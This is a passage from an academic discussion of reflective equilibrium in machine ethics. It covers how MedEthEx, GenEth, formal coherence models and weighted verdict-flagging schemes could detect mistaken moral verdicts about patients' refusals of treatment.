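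The generalisation principle can't decide between the two options, because Hooker and Kim assume that both satisfy it. Their argument depends on their definition of autonomy. An ethicist who thinks patients' wishes about privacy matter could reject that definition because it gives the wrong answer in cases like this one, and the dispute would again be between a definition and a verdict.

The generalisation principle can also reject a plan for a reason most people would not give. It rejects the theft because shops would respond by improving their security, but most people would say the theft is wrong because the watch belongs to someone else. If shops never responded to theft, the same plan would pass, although Hooker and Kim's other principles might still forbid it. Hooker and Kim acknowledge that people must still identify the maximal plans and judge what it is rational to believe. Their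 method does not show how to recognise a person's real reasons, so a dishonest driver could go on insisting that only appointments with his boss matter.

### General convictions

Rawls counted general claims among considered judgments, so an ethicist may be more confident in a principle than in a verdict before she tests the principle on any cases. When the two conflict, that confidence gives her a reason to doubt the verdict.

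Powers takes an example from Kant, who held that people should always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. This principle makes no distinction between men and women, but Kant also accepted that husbands were superior to wives, a view people around him found unremarkable. Powers describes the superiority of husbands as an extra parameter that would reconcile the principle with a bad verdict on marriage, but does not claim that Kant reasoned this way. The same parameter would also excuse inequality in income and public life. Someone who found the original principle convincing could have rejected the verdict on marriage instead.

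The example is persuasive partly because modern readers already know which side was wrong. Many of Kant's contemporaries were probably as confident in their views about husbands and wives as in any principle, so relying on confidence alone would not have corrected those views.

A learned principle starts at a further disadvantage because nobody is convinced of it at first. Few people have an opinion on whether the bound for benefit should be −3 or −2. But an ethicist can consider MedEthEx's whole principle stated in plain words, as a rule about when staff should try again. If she finds it convincing, the principle gains an authority it lacked when the program produced it.

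An ethicist may, however, be convinced of a principle only because she imagined several cases and liked the answers, in which case its authority still comes from verdicts. Weinberg notes that philosophers who test theories of knowledge against cases assume that people are better at judging cases than at recognising correct principles. If that is also true in ethics, she should usually trust her verdict over her impression of a principle. Beckstead thinks moral judgments about both cases and principles are less reliable than most people believe, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers see cases can also affect which principles they endorse. An ethicist's sense of what is plausible is probably more reliable for short, familiar claims, such as that staff should respect an informed choice, than for a set of clauses with numerical thresholds.

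### Background theories

A principle can also gain support from theories about other subjects. Suppose the ethicist's views on contracts, sales and medical research lead her to accept a general account of consent, on which a choice based on false information carries less weight. The account supports the rule that staff should try again when a patient is misinformed, and counts against her verdict that they should accept the misinformed patient's refusal of an antibiotic.

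Daniels required this kind of support to meet the *independence constraint*. Background theories should show that a principle is more acceptable than its rivals for reasons at least partly independent of how well it fits the considered judgments it is meant to explain. Otherwise, he argued, the principle has no more support than it would have in a narrow equilibrium.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example of circular support. Someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a matching principle of justice. She defends the principle with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together they imply the principle. But if her only reason for denying responsibility is her conviction that nobody should be very badly off, the theories give the principle no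 support beyond that conviction.

A system given only verdicts cannot meet the constraint, because any support it could offer for a principle would come from the verdicts that produced that principle. A second system trained on related cases may not help either. GenEth's principle for medication reminders gives the same answers as MedEthEx's principle for refusals of treatment, but this agreement may not be independent confirmation. The Andersons relied on Buchanan and Brock's work for verdicts in both areas, so a mistake in that work could have affected both principles.

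Some philosophers find the constraint unnecessary. Michael DePaul argues that someone who invented background beliefs to suit her moral judgments would not be following reflective equilibrium in the first place. Daniels was also worried about principles that fit the judgments by accident, as a scientific generalisation can fit observations without being a law. The entry reports the suggestion that a large enough number of cases would expose such principles. A system could test its principle on verdicts it had not seen, which would expose an accidental fit to the training cases but not a bias that the training and test verdicts share.

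MedEthEx does draw on a source other than its verdicts, since it takes its duties from Beauchamp and Childress. The Andersons also compared its principle with Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. The verdict on the winter vaccine led to a principle that reverses this priority. Ross's view might count against that verdict, but less than it appears to, because his duty was not to injure others, and staff who accept a refusal do not injure the patient. Preventing an illness arguably falls under beneficence instead.

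Background theories can also discredit a verdict by explaining what caused it. Hanson identifies two widely accepted signs that a strong intuition may be mistaken. One is an arbitrary origin. People would trust their moral intuitions less if they learned that an experiment had implanted them at random. The other is a hidden bias towards oneself or one's group, as when slaveholders sincerely believed that slaves could not manage freedom. He also mentions the intuition that one should badger bystanders with advice about their health, which looks suspect if the real motive is to feel superior. An ethicist who wants staff to press a patient again could ask whether she has the same motive.

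Hanson argues that intuitions about health care show both signs and are therefore less reliable than other moral intuitions. He bases this on his own theory of how health behaviour evolved, and acknowledges that no account of its origins is widely accepted. But if intuitions about health care are generally suspect, the twelve verdicts behind the hospital's rule are as doubtful as the thirteenth. To favour the rule, the ethicist needs an explanation that applies to the thirteenth verdict in particular, such as the woman's resemblance to her sister.

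### The particularist objection

Particularists deny that sound moral judgment depends on principles. They hold that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Someone's enjoyment is usually a reason for an action, for example, but a torturer's enjoyment does nothing to justify torture. If so, a principle drawn from earlier cases does not show how features will combine in the next one, and the fact that a sound verdict breaks a principle is no reason against it. Hanson cites Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, as thinking that people should not doubt their intuitions about cases.

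Ross disagreed with this view of moral features because he thought a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it. MedEthEx's lower bounds rely on a similar assumption, so a particularist would reject dominance.

The disagreement is over whether a conflict with a principle can be evidence that a verdict was already unsound. A particularist can answer that patterns in past cases are poor evidence about new ones. But if so, MedEthEx also has no basis for its answers in the 14 cases outside its training set. Particularism would therefore be a reason to keep the ethicist's verdict, but it would not help the Andersons, who want a principle that a machine can apply to new cases.

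Particularists can still revise their verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a version of reflective equilibrium without principles, in which a person brings her judgments into line with each other. GenEth's contradiction check works in roughly this way when it prompts a user to compare two cases.

Particularists are also right that an outlier may be the first sign of an unrecorded moral feature. The GenEth user's verdict that the system should notify the overseer about an unresponsive patient contradicted an earlier verdict. A system that followed the trend might have dismissed the new verdict as noise, even though the patient could have been in danger.

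Beckstead thinks that a few counterexamples should rarely defeat a good theory, but that one can when the theory has implications its supporters did not intend, the case is unlike those they considered when constructing it, and people have firm opinions about cases of that kind. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. In Hell One, some people suffer greatly. Hell Two contains the same people and many others who suffer slightly less. The view implies that Hell Two is better because its average is higher. People who found the view attractive had mostly been thinking about lives that go well, so the counterexample exposed something they had overlooked.

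The unresponsive patient meets these conditions fairly well. Silence is a different kind of response from refusal, and most people would want someone to check on the patient. The winter vaccine case is less clear, because it closely resembles the cases the principle came from and an ethicist might not feel strongly about it. If she thinks a new feature explains her verdict, she can consider whether it would change her mind in other cases. If it matters only in this one, it may not be her real reason, just as the appointment was not the ambulance driver's.

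## Formal models that revise both verdicts and principles

Rawls gave no rule for deciding when the support for a principle outweighs a verdict. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) propose one as part of a model that a computer can run, in response to critics who suspected that reflective equilibrium was only a set of appealing metaphors. The model penalizes giving up verdicts and complicating principles, and an imaginary agent looks for the combination of verdicts and principles with the lowest total penalty.

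### Commitments and theories

The model starts with a *sentence pool*, a finite list of sentences that bear on a topic, together with their negations. A fixed set of arguments determines which sentences follow from which.

The agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They can be verdicts or general claims, and she need not have a view on every sentence. She may not accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can still be inconsistent as a whole, as when she accepts a rule and a verdict that the rule excludes. Her *theory* is a set of principles from the same pool of sentences, and it must be consistent. The theory's *content* is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

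Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven numbered sentences that have no subject matter. They can stand for the hospital's problem. Let sentences 1 and 2 be two rival rules about refusals of treatment, and let sentences 3 to 7 be the verdicts that staff should try again with patients 3 to 7. The inferences in the paper then give the rules these consequences:

| | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Patient 6 | Patient 7 |
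|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Try again | Try again | Try again | Accept | No answer |
| Rule 2 | No answer | Accept | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The rules give conflicting verdicts on patients 4 and 6, so anyone who accepts one rule must reject the other. The content of rule 1 therefore has six sentences: the rule itself, the rejection of rule 2 and four verdicts.

### The three measures

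The model scores a combination of commitments and theory on three measures. Each score is 1 − x², where x is a shortfall expressed as a fraction, so the penalty grows disproportionately as the shortfall increases.

*Account* is the degree to which the theory's content matches the commitments. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but on which the agent has no view. With N sentences in the pool, not counting negations:

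A = 1 − (total penalty / N)²

*Systematicity* rewards a theory for implying a lot with few principles:

S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the content))²

A theory with no principles scores 0 for systematicity. A theory with a single principle always scores 1, which Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, identifies as a flaw. The lone principle "try again with patient 3" counts as just as systematic as rule 1, though nothing else follows from it.

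*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the agent has kept the commitments she began with. New commitments cost nothing:

F = 1 − (number of initial commitments dropped or reversed / N)²

The overall score, Z, is a weighted sum:

Z = α<sub>A</sub>A + α<sub>S</sub>S + α<sub>F</sub>F

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples.

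### Revising in turn

The agent starts with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory, then alternates between two steps. In the first, she holds her commitments fixed and picks the consistent theory that gives the highest Z. In the second, she holds the theory fixed and picks the set of commitments that gives the highest Z. If options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. She stops when neither step changes anything, which is called a *fixed point*.

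Beisbart and colleagues prove that no step lowers Z and that every process ends. No step lowers Z because the agent can always keep her present theory or set of commitments, so she never has to accept a worse one. Every process ends because, under the rule about ties, she moves only when the move raises Z. She can therefore never return to a state she has left, and there are only finitely many states. Freivogel counts about 2.5 million states for the seven-sentence example.

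A *fixed point* is a state that the agent cannot improve by changing only her theory or only her commitments. A *global optimum* is a state with the highest Z of all states, including those she could reach only by changing both at once. The theory and commitments in a global optimum may still contradict each other, so Beisbart and colleagues call it an equilibrium only if they are consistent. It is a *full* equilibrium if the theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

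Fixed points are often, but not always, global optima and full equilibria. In 500 runs from random initial commitments, 95 per cent of the fixed points were global optima, and 75 per cent of those were full equilibria. In another 500 runs, which used the paper's four examples with random weights, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

### How the model gives up a verdict

In one of the paper's examples, the ethicist initially thinks that staff should try again with patients 3, 4, 5 and 7 and accept patient 6's refusal. Rule 1 gives the same answers for patients 3 to 6 but no answer for patient 7. Beisbart and colleagues report where the process ends, and the table traces the steps with their formulas and weights, starting with no theory.

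| Step | Theory | Commitments | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Five verdicts | 0.490 | 0 | 1 | 0.271 |
| 1. Revise theory | Rule 1, and "try again with patient 7" | Five verdicts | 0.993 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 2. Revise commitments | As before | Five verdicts, rule 1, rejection of rule 2 | 1 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.989 |
| 3. Revise theory | Rule 1 | As before | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
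| 4. Revise commitments | Rule 1 | As before, without the verdict on patient 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |

After the first step, the theory has a special principle for patient 7, much as GenEth's learner adds a clause for a case that its principle misses. After the second, the theory implies every verdict and nothing is in conflict, but the process continues. Step 3 removes the special principle, which lowers account by 0.35/49 (about 0.007) and raises systematicity by 0.55/49 (about 0.011). The theory no longer accounts for the verdict on patient 7, and step 4 gives that verdict up. This restores the lost 0.007 in account and lowers faithfulness by only 0.10/49 (about 0.002). Two more steps change nothing, and the agent has reached a full equilibrium.

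The ethicist gave up her verdict on patient 7 because it had no connection with her other views, although it didn't contradict anything. She now has no view on that patient. Beisbart and colleagues find this plausible as a picture of reflective equilibrium, but it's a doubtful result for the hospital, because Rule 1 gives staff no guidance about patient 7 and her verdict was the only guidance they had.

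The paper also includes more familiar conflicts. In one, the agent accepts rule 2 but also thinks that staff should try again with patients 3, 4 and 5. Rule 2 implies that staff should accept patient 4's refusal, so her commitments are inconsistent. She adopts rule 1 as her theory because it fits the three verdicts. She then rejects rule 2, so her verdicts have led her to give up a general claim.

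In another example she thinks that staff should try again with all five patients. These verdicts are consistent, but neither rule fits them all. With rule 1 she reverses her verdict on patient 6 and drops the one on patient 7. With rule 2 she reverses her verdict on patient 4 and drops the one on patient 3. Both outcomes score 0.992, and the program chooses between them at random. Beisbart and colleagues accept this because the starting point is symmetrical. But a hospital could hardly decide at random which patient's case the ethicist had got wrong, and it might be better to treat the tie as a reason to look for a third rule.

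### Which weights keep every verdict

The example of patient 7 offers three ways of dealing with a verdict that rule 1 does not cover:

| Response | Measure that falls | Cost to Z |
|---|---|---|
| Add a principle for patient 7 | Systematicity | α<sub>S</sub>/49 |
| Give up the verdict | Faithfulness | α<sub>F</sub>/49 |
| Keep the verdict but leave it outside the theory | Account | α<sub>A</sub>/49 |

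The global optimum is the response that sacrifices the criterion with the smallest weight. With the paper's weights, that means giving up the verdict. MedEthEx and GenEth always revise the principle to fit the verdict instead, which reduces systematicity. An agent in this model would do the same if systematicity had the smallest weight.

An agent who revises principles and verdicts in turn may also keep every verdict under other weights, because she considers each change separately. Suppose the weights for account and systematicity are swapped, to 0.55 and 0.35, and faithfulness stays at 0.10. The first two steps go as before, but the third does not, because the weighted loss in account from removing the special principle now exceeds the weighted gain in systematicity. Dropping only the verdict on patient 7 would also lower Z. The process therefore stops with all five verdicts intact and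 a score of 0.993, although giving up the principle and that verdict together would raise the score to 0.998.

A stricter condition guarantees that no initial commitment ever changes, whatever the theory. Suppose the theory contradicts or fails to imply k of them. Keeping all k costs α<sub>A</sub>k²/N². Giving up one costs α<sub>A</sub>(k − 1)²/N² in account and α<sub>F</sub>/N² in faithfulness. The agent keeps them all if

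α<sub>F</sub> > (2k − 1)α<sub>A</sub>

One misfit survives if faithfulness has more weight than account, and two survive if it has more than three times as much. A pool of seven sentences can contain at most seven misfits, so all of them survive if faithfulness has more than 13 times the weight of account.

High faithfulness alone doesn't reproduce MedEthEx, because the theory also has to fit the verdicts. Beisbart and colleagues show that if account has no weight, the agent keeps her initial commitments and adopts a maximally systematic theory that may have nothing to do with them. Account must have enough weight relative to systematicity that the agent adds a principle rather than leave a verdict unexplained. In the example, weights of 0.06 for account, 0.02 for systematicity and 0.92 for faithfulness are enough for the ethicist to keep her five verdicts and for the theory to retain its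 special principle for patient 7.

With a very high weight on faithfulness, one-directional revision is a limiting case of the model as long as the verdicts are consistent. The two differ when no clauses can fit all the verdicts, as with the misinformed refusal of a life-saving antibiotic. MedEthEx's learner can't succeed there, but an agent with this weighting would keep the conflicting verdicts, adopt a theory that fits most of them and stop.

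At the opposite extreme, faithfulness has no weight, so the score does not depend on the agent's initial verdicts. Freivogel proves that every global optimum then consists of a single principle and its consequences, and any consistent principle will do. An ethicist who started with all five verdicts could equally well end up with rule 1, rule 2 or only the view that staff should try again with patient 3.

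### Simulations of conservatism

In this model, the objection that reflective equilibrium merely tidies up what people already believe becomes a question about weights. In the poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tests the objection by simulating 11,250 set-ups, which combine 225 networks of inferences with 25 sets of initial commitments and two settings of the weights.

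He compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. *Streamlining* finds a minimal set of axioms for the initial commitments, then adjusts the commitments to match the axioms' consequences exactly. *Simplistic adaptation* keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. Streamlining is closer to MedEthEx, which also looks for a compact set of statements that reproduces the verdicts it receives.

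The comparison covered how far the final commitments were from the initial ones, whether inconsistencies survived, and how simple the resulting axioms were. The results depended on the settings. In one set of results, the model did worse than streamlining on distance, worse than simplistic adaptation at removing inconsistencies, and about as well as streamlining on simplicity. In the other set, it did better than the same baselines on all three measures. Freivogel concluded that the model does significantly better than the baselines with specific weights, and that the settings that do well generally put a lot of weight on account and systematicity.

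This answers the charge that the method cannot move people far from their starting point. It doesn't show that they move in the right direction, since the simulated sentences have no content and there is no fact about which initial commitments were mistaken. Almost everyone would count removing an inconsistency as an improvement, but moving further from the initial commitments is an improvement only if those commitments were poor. For an ethicist whose verdicts were mostly sound, it would be a loss.

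There is also reason not to treat the favourable weights as a general recommendation. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the original model and three variants in a broad range of set-ups, changing the measures from quadratic to linear and altering how the agent searches for revisions. They recorded how often the processes reached consistency, global optima and full equilibria. The results depended so heavily on details such as sentence pool size and weights that they drew no general conclusion about which variant performs best. They advise choosing a model for the particular context, so a hospital could not assume that weights from someone else's simulation would suit its own case.

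The linear version makes the role of the weights easier to see. Freivogel proves that in this version, if account has more weight than faithfulness, every global optimum is a full equilibrium. The agent then always revises her commitments to fit the theory when the two conflict. In the quadratic version the change is gradual, because an agent may give up one or two of her commitments and keep the rest.

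### Coherence without a separate theory

Another approach does not distinguish theory from commitments. In 1998 the philosopher Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proposed treating coherence as a problem of satisfying constraints between claims. A positive constraint joins two claims that support each other and is satisfied if a person accepts both or rejects both. A negative constraint joins two claims that conflict and is satisfied if the person accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the task is to accept or reject each claim so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

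Any claim can be rejected. The hospital's old rule has a positive constraint with each of the twelve earlier verdicts that fit it, and a negative constraint with the new verdict on the woman who refused antibiotics. Accepting the rule and the twelve earlier verdicts and rejecting the new one satisfies all thirteen constraints, so a system that worked this way could treat the new verdict as the mistake.

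But rejecting the rule and all twelve earlier verdicts, and accepting only the verdict about the woman, also satisfies all thirteen constraints. Every solution has a mirror image, because swapping "accepted" and "rejected" throughout doesn't change which constraints are satisfied. Choosing between a solution and its mirror image therefore requires something besides the constraints.

The network also has difficulty when it includes both the old rule and the amended one, which has an exception for fatal refusals and near-certain cures. The amended rule supports all thirteen verdicts and conflicts with the old rule, which brings the total to 27 constraints. If all have the same weight, accepting both rules satisfies 25 of them and accepting only one satisfies 15, so the best solution would accept two rules that contradict each other. To prevent this, the conflict between the rules would need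 more than eleven times the weight of an ordinary constraint. Even then, accepting the old rule and rejecting the thirteenth verdict would tie with accepting both the amended rule and that verdict, since the network has no measure of simplicity that could separate them.

Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents*, apply the approach to a patient who receives the wrong treatment after a doctor follows an AI system's recommendation. They use equally weighted constraints to connect 30 claims about who is responsible, including moral principles, facts about the case and analogies with other accidents. Each claim starts with a value between −1 (strong disagreement) and 1 (strong agreement).

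The program then updates all the values together in rounds. In each round, a claim's value shrinks by 5 per cent and moves up or down according to the values of the claims connected to it. When the values settle, the program accepts the claims with values above zero and rejects the others.

Ge and Zhu set the starting values of ethical claims from public preferences, such as the average answer in a survey. For testable claims, they use the result of an investigation. If an investigation finds a 0.9 probability that the algorithm had a design error, the claim that it did starts at 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A high starting value makes a claim more likely to survive but does not guarantee that it will, so the model can still reject a claim supported by strong evidence.

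They tried three scenarios:

- With strong evidence of a design error, the program held both the developer and the doctor responsible.
- With evidence of malpractice by the doctor, starting at 0.6, it held only the doctor responsible.
- When two claims in favour of collective responsibility started at 0.8, it held no individual responsible.

The first two results reflect differences in what happened. The third depends on the assumption that society already believes in sharing responsibility, perhaps because a government enforces the belief. Ge and Zhu regard this sensitivity as an advantage, since people's views and circumstances change, and they state that the result is "not necessarily truth-conducive". That may be acceptable in a procedure meant to find an attribution that the parties can accept, but it would be a serious weakness in one meant to detect an ethicist's mistakes, because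 a popular error would start with a high value.

Beisbart and colleagues object that Thagard's approach leaves out the core of reflective equilibrium because it does not compare commitments with a separate theory. Thagard's networks can reject either a principle or a verdict, but they represent both as claims of the same kind. They have no equivalent of the step in which someone considers a principle as an account of her own verdicts and asks whether to keep those verdicts.

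### What the models take for granted

Both kinds of model need someone to specify in advance which claims support or exclude which others. People often disagree about these relations when a moral principle is stated in ordinary language. Two ethicists can accept the rule that staff should try again when a patient doesn't understand the choice, and still disagree about whether it covers a patient who understands the facts but refuses to believe them. The model of Beisbart and colleagues would need a separate argument for each answer, settled in advance.

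The fixed sentence pool also prevents the agent from discovering a distinction she had overlooked, though she can still change her mind about a verdict. The GenEth user could add interaction as a new feature when the case of the unresponsive patient required it, but an agent in the 2021 model could consider interaction only if the pool had included a sentence about it from the start.

The model of Beisbart and colleagues gives every initial commitment the same weight, so it cannot represent a person being surer of one verdict than another. The conviction that racial discrimination is unjust would be no better protected from revision than a guess about a single patient. They say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, and that they left them out to limit the number of adjustable quantities. Goodman's test depends on knowing which of two conflicting commitments a person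 is less willing to give up, which the model does not record.

The three existing weights already need a justification. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the weights are characteristic of reflective equilibrium itself, vary with the topic, or are up to the agent. If they are up to the agent, she could choose whichever weights let her keep her favourite verdict, and Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that the method might then seem quite arbitrary. They suggest choosing weights that produce the results proponents of reflective equilibrium expect. This would make the model a better description of the method, but it would give no independent reason to trust the method's answers.

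A higher Z doesn't make a view more likely to be true, and Freivogel shows that it doesn't always make the view more coherent either. He returns to the agent who wants staff to try again with all five patients. With the original weights, one optimum is rule 1 with all its consequences, which is consistent and scores 0.992. With the weights for account and faithfulness swapped, an agent who adopts rule 1 does best to keep all five verdicts. She then holds that staff should try again with patient 6, although her theory implies the opposite. Her views were consistent at the start and are now inconsistent, but this position also scores 0.992.

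Even the highest possible score does not guarantee good verdicts. The doctor who, to save time, accepts every refusal holds verdicts that one short principle implies. Once he adopts the principle and its consequences, he scores 1 on all three measures. Freivogel proves that a state with a perfect score is a global optimum whatever the weights, so under the model the doctor would have no reason to change any verdict.

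## How a system could flag a verdict as the likely error

A system *flags* a verdict when it marks it as a likely error and returns it to people for review, without changing it. MedEthEx never does this, and GenEth comes close only when two cases share a profile or a verdict has no duty in its favour. A program that flagged verdicts for conflicting with a learned principle would need a way to distinguish mistaken verdicts from other causes of conflict.

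### Five causes of a conflict

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | The ethicist was thinking of her sister when she judged the woman with the infection. | She reverses the verdict when she judges the case afresh, or finds a cause for it that has no bearing on the patient. |
| Misdescribed case | She rated a refusal as fully autonomous, but the patient was acting on a fear that would pass. | A colleague who rates the duties without knowing the verdict gives different numbers, and the new profile fits the principle. |
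| Missing feature | A patient doesn't respond to a reminder, and none of the duties concerns interaction. | Her verdict is stable, and the feature she names also changes her verdict in other pairs of cases. |
| Scale too coarse | Relief from debilitating symptoms has the same score as a little extra comfort. | She names the same duties in both cases but thinks that one of them matters much more in one case. |
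| Wrong principle | The learner left a bound low because no case had tested it. | Verdict and ratings are stable, and other verdicts on similar cases depart from the principle in the same direction. |

Anderson and Anderson hoped to trace disputes between ethicists to different features, ratings or relative weights, which covers part of this diagnosis, but they did not include the possibility that somebody made a mistake.

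Ratings can also go out of date. Anderson and Anderson separate features from what they call meta-features, such as time and probability, which affect a feature's value. A patient in severe pain on Monday may think clearly on Wednesday, so the autonomy rating should be updated even though nobody's moral view has changed.

Some kinds of case deserve a second look. Colombo (2024) argues that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it works as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually gives good quick judgements but can be wrong when a case is unfamiliar, underdescribed or controversial. An ethicist who relied on this shortcut in such a case may have reached the wrong verdict. However, a principle learned from ordinary cases is also least reliable in unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliarity is a reason to doubt both the verdict and the principle.

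The profiles are better evidence, because some of MedEthEx's answers follow from its training verdicts while others depend on a choice the learner made. Of the 18 possible cases, 14 are outside the training set, and for 12 of those the four training verdicts and dominance allow only one answer. For example, if staff should accept a fully autonomous refusal when severe harm and a severe loss of benefit are at stake, they should also accept one when less is at stake.

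In the other two profiles, (2, 0, −2) and (4, 0, −2), a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous risks harm but no loss of benefit. No training verdict settles these cases. The learner outputs Try Again because it favors clauses that restrict few duties.

The winter vaccine case has the profile (2, 0, −2). The ethicist's verdict is that staff should accept a misinformed refusal of a vaccine against a mild illness. This contradicts only the learner's guess, so the principle is the first place to look for the error. She also says staff should accept a misinformed refusal of a life-saving antibiotic, a case with the profile (4, 4, −2). That verdict contradicts an answer that already follows from the cancer verdict. No change to the principle's clauses can remove this contradiction, so the error must lie in one of the verdicts, the ratings, the scale or the list of duties.

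### Comparing the cost of a clause with the cost of a verdict

One way to decide whether to flag a verdict is to put a price on accommodating it. Beisbart and colleagues' function Z does this for sentences, and a simpler count works for clauses. Suppose the system charges 1 for each clause, 1 for each binding bound and a penalty *r* for each verdict it leaves out. It then takes four steps:

1. Find the cheapest principle that fits every verdict, including the new one.
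2. Find the cheapest principle that fits every verdict except the new one.
3. Subtract the second cost from the first.
4. Flag the new verdict if the difference is greater than *r*.

A principle that fits the winter vaccine verdict and the four training verdicts needs five clauses and 11 binding bounds, for a total of 16. Without the winter vaccine verdict, four clauses and eight bounds are enough, for a total of 12. Fitting the verdict therefore adds one clause and three bounds, or 4 in total, and the system flags the verdict if *r* is less than 4.

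Further verdicts of the same kind change the comparison. Suppose another patient, misled by a similar rumour, refuses a nasal spray that would prevent a mild illness, and the ethicist again says Accept. This case has the same profile as the earlier one, so the longer principle already fits the new verdict, but the shorter one now has to leave out two.

| Penalty *r* | One such verdict | Two | Three |
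|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 1.5 | Flag | Flag | Keep |
| 3 | Flag | Keep | Keep |
| 5 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

So a single departure counts against the verdict, while a run of similar departures counts against the principle.

The penalty *r* can be calculated from the ethicist's estimated error rate, *e*. If each extra clause or bound makes a principle half as plausible before anyone sees the verdicts, *r* is the base-2 logarithm of (1 − *e*)/*e*. An error rate of 10 per cent gives a penalty of about 3.2, so the system flags the winter vaccine verdict. At 5 per cent the penalty is about 4.2, and the system keeps the verdict. Flagging and keeping it score equally at an error rate of 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent.

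This calculation assumes that only the newest verdict can be wrong. If the system may leave out any one of the five, the result is quite different:

| Verdict left out | Clauses | Binding bounds | Cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Winter vaccine | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Religious patient | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Facial growth | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Virus symptoms | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Incurable cancer | 3 | 5 | 8 |

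The options with the lowest total leave out either the verdict on the cancer patient or the one on the patient with a virus. In both cases the resulting principle has no bound on harm prevention, so staff would ignore harm when deciding whether to try again. If the system may leave out two verdicts, it does even worse. It can drop both Try Again verdicts and learn a single clause that accepts every refusal, for a total of 2 + 2*r*, which is the lowest for any penalty between 1 and 6.

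Five verdicts are too few for simplicity to be a guide, because almost any verdict looks like an exception. More verdicts make the comparison more sensible. Suppose the file gains three:

- staff should try again when a misinformed patient refuses a vaccine against a severe disease;
- staff should accept another refusal with the same profile as the virus case;
- staff should try again with another patient who has the same profile as the cancer patient.

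None of these contradicts the original principle. But a principle that also fits the winter vaccine verdict now needs six clauses and 14 bounds, for a total of 20, while the original principle still totals 12. For any penalty between 4 and 8, leaving out only the winter vaccine verdict gives a lower total than every alternative. With a penalty of 5, the system would keep that verdict when using the small file and flag it when using the larger one.

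### Finding the smallest set of verdicts to remove

When no set of clauses can fit all the verdicts, the penalty for adding a clause is irrelevant. A system can instead look for the smallest set of verdicts whose removal makes the rest consistent. Computer scientists use the same idea to repair inconsistent databases and to locate faulty components in machines.

Conflicts between verdicts are easy to find when clauses have only lower bounds. A system can write each verdict as a profile of how much better the preferred action does than the alternative, then add the profiles of two verdicts. If no number in the sum is above zero, the two verdicts together violate dominance and no principle fits both.

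| Pair of verdicts | Profiles | Sum | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic and cancer | (−4, −4, 2) and (2, 2, −2) | (−2, −2, 0) | Yes |
| Antibiotic and facial growth | (−4, −4, 2) and (0, 4, −2) | (−4, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Winter vaccine and cancer | (−2, 0, 2) and (2, 2, −2) | (0, 2, 0) | No |

The antibiotic verdict conflicts with the cancer and facial growth verdicts, which don't conflict with each other. Removing the antibiotic verdict resolves both conflicts, while keeping it would mean removing the other two. The system would therefore flag the antibiotic verdict as the likely error. It would flag nothing in the winter vaccine case, where the verdicts are consistent.

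There can also be several smallest sets. Suppose the ethicist adds a verdict that staff should accept a misinformed refusal of a drug that would probably prevent a severe stroke and slightly improve the patient's daily life. The profile for Accept is (−4, −2, 2), which conflicts with the cancer verdict but not with the facial growth verdict. Now no single removal is enough, and three pairs would do:

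- the antibiotic and stroke verdicts;
- the antibiotic and cancer verdicts;
- the cancer and facial growth verdicts.

If a verdict belonged to every smallest set, the system could flag it with some confidence, but none does here. Choosing one set at random would conceal the uncertainty. The system would do better to show the ethicist all three sets and ask her first about the antibiotic and cancer verdicts, which appear most often and conflict with each other. If she keeps the antibiotic verdict, she must give up the cancer and facial growth verdicts. If she keeps the cancer verdict, she must give up the antibiotic and stroke verdicts. If she is unwilling to give up any of them, that suggests the profiles are missing a feature.

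Counting verdicts treats them all as equally reliable and independent, so if the cancer and facial growth verdicts came from the same source, there is less reason to think the antibiotic verdict is the error.

### Weighting verdicts

Anderson and Anderson suggested in 2014 that probabilistic inductive learning could tie a clause's certainty to the size of the majority behind it, but their learner would still have to fit every verdict. To help the system flag errors, weights would have to be attached to verdicts instead of to clauses, so that the learner would incur only a small penalty for leaving out a weakly supported verdict.

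Suppose five ethicists vote on a case, each is right 70 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by 7/3. The weight in the table is the number of doublings needed to get from even odds to the resulting odds, so it can be compared with the penalty *r*. The last column applies this weight to the winter vaccine verdict, which costs 4 to accommodate if the older verdicts stay fixed.

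| Vote | Odds that the majority is right | Weight | Winter vaccine verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 69 to 1 | 6.1 | Keep |
| 4 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 3.7 | Flag |
| 3 to 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.2 | Flag |

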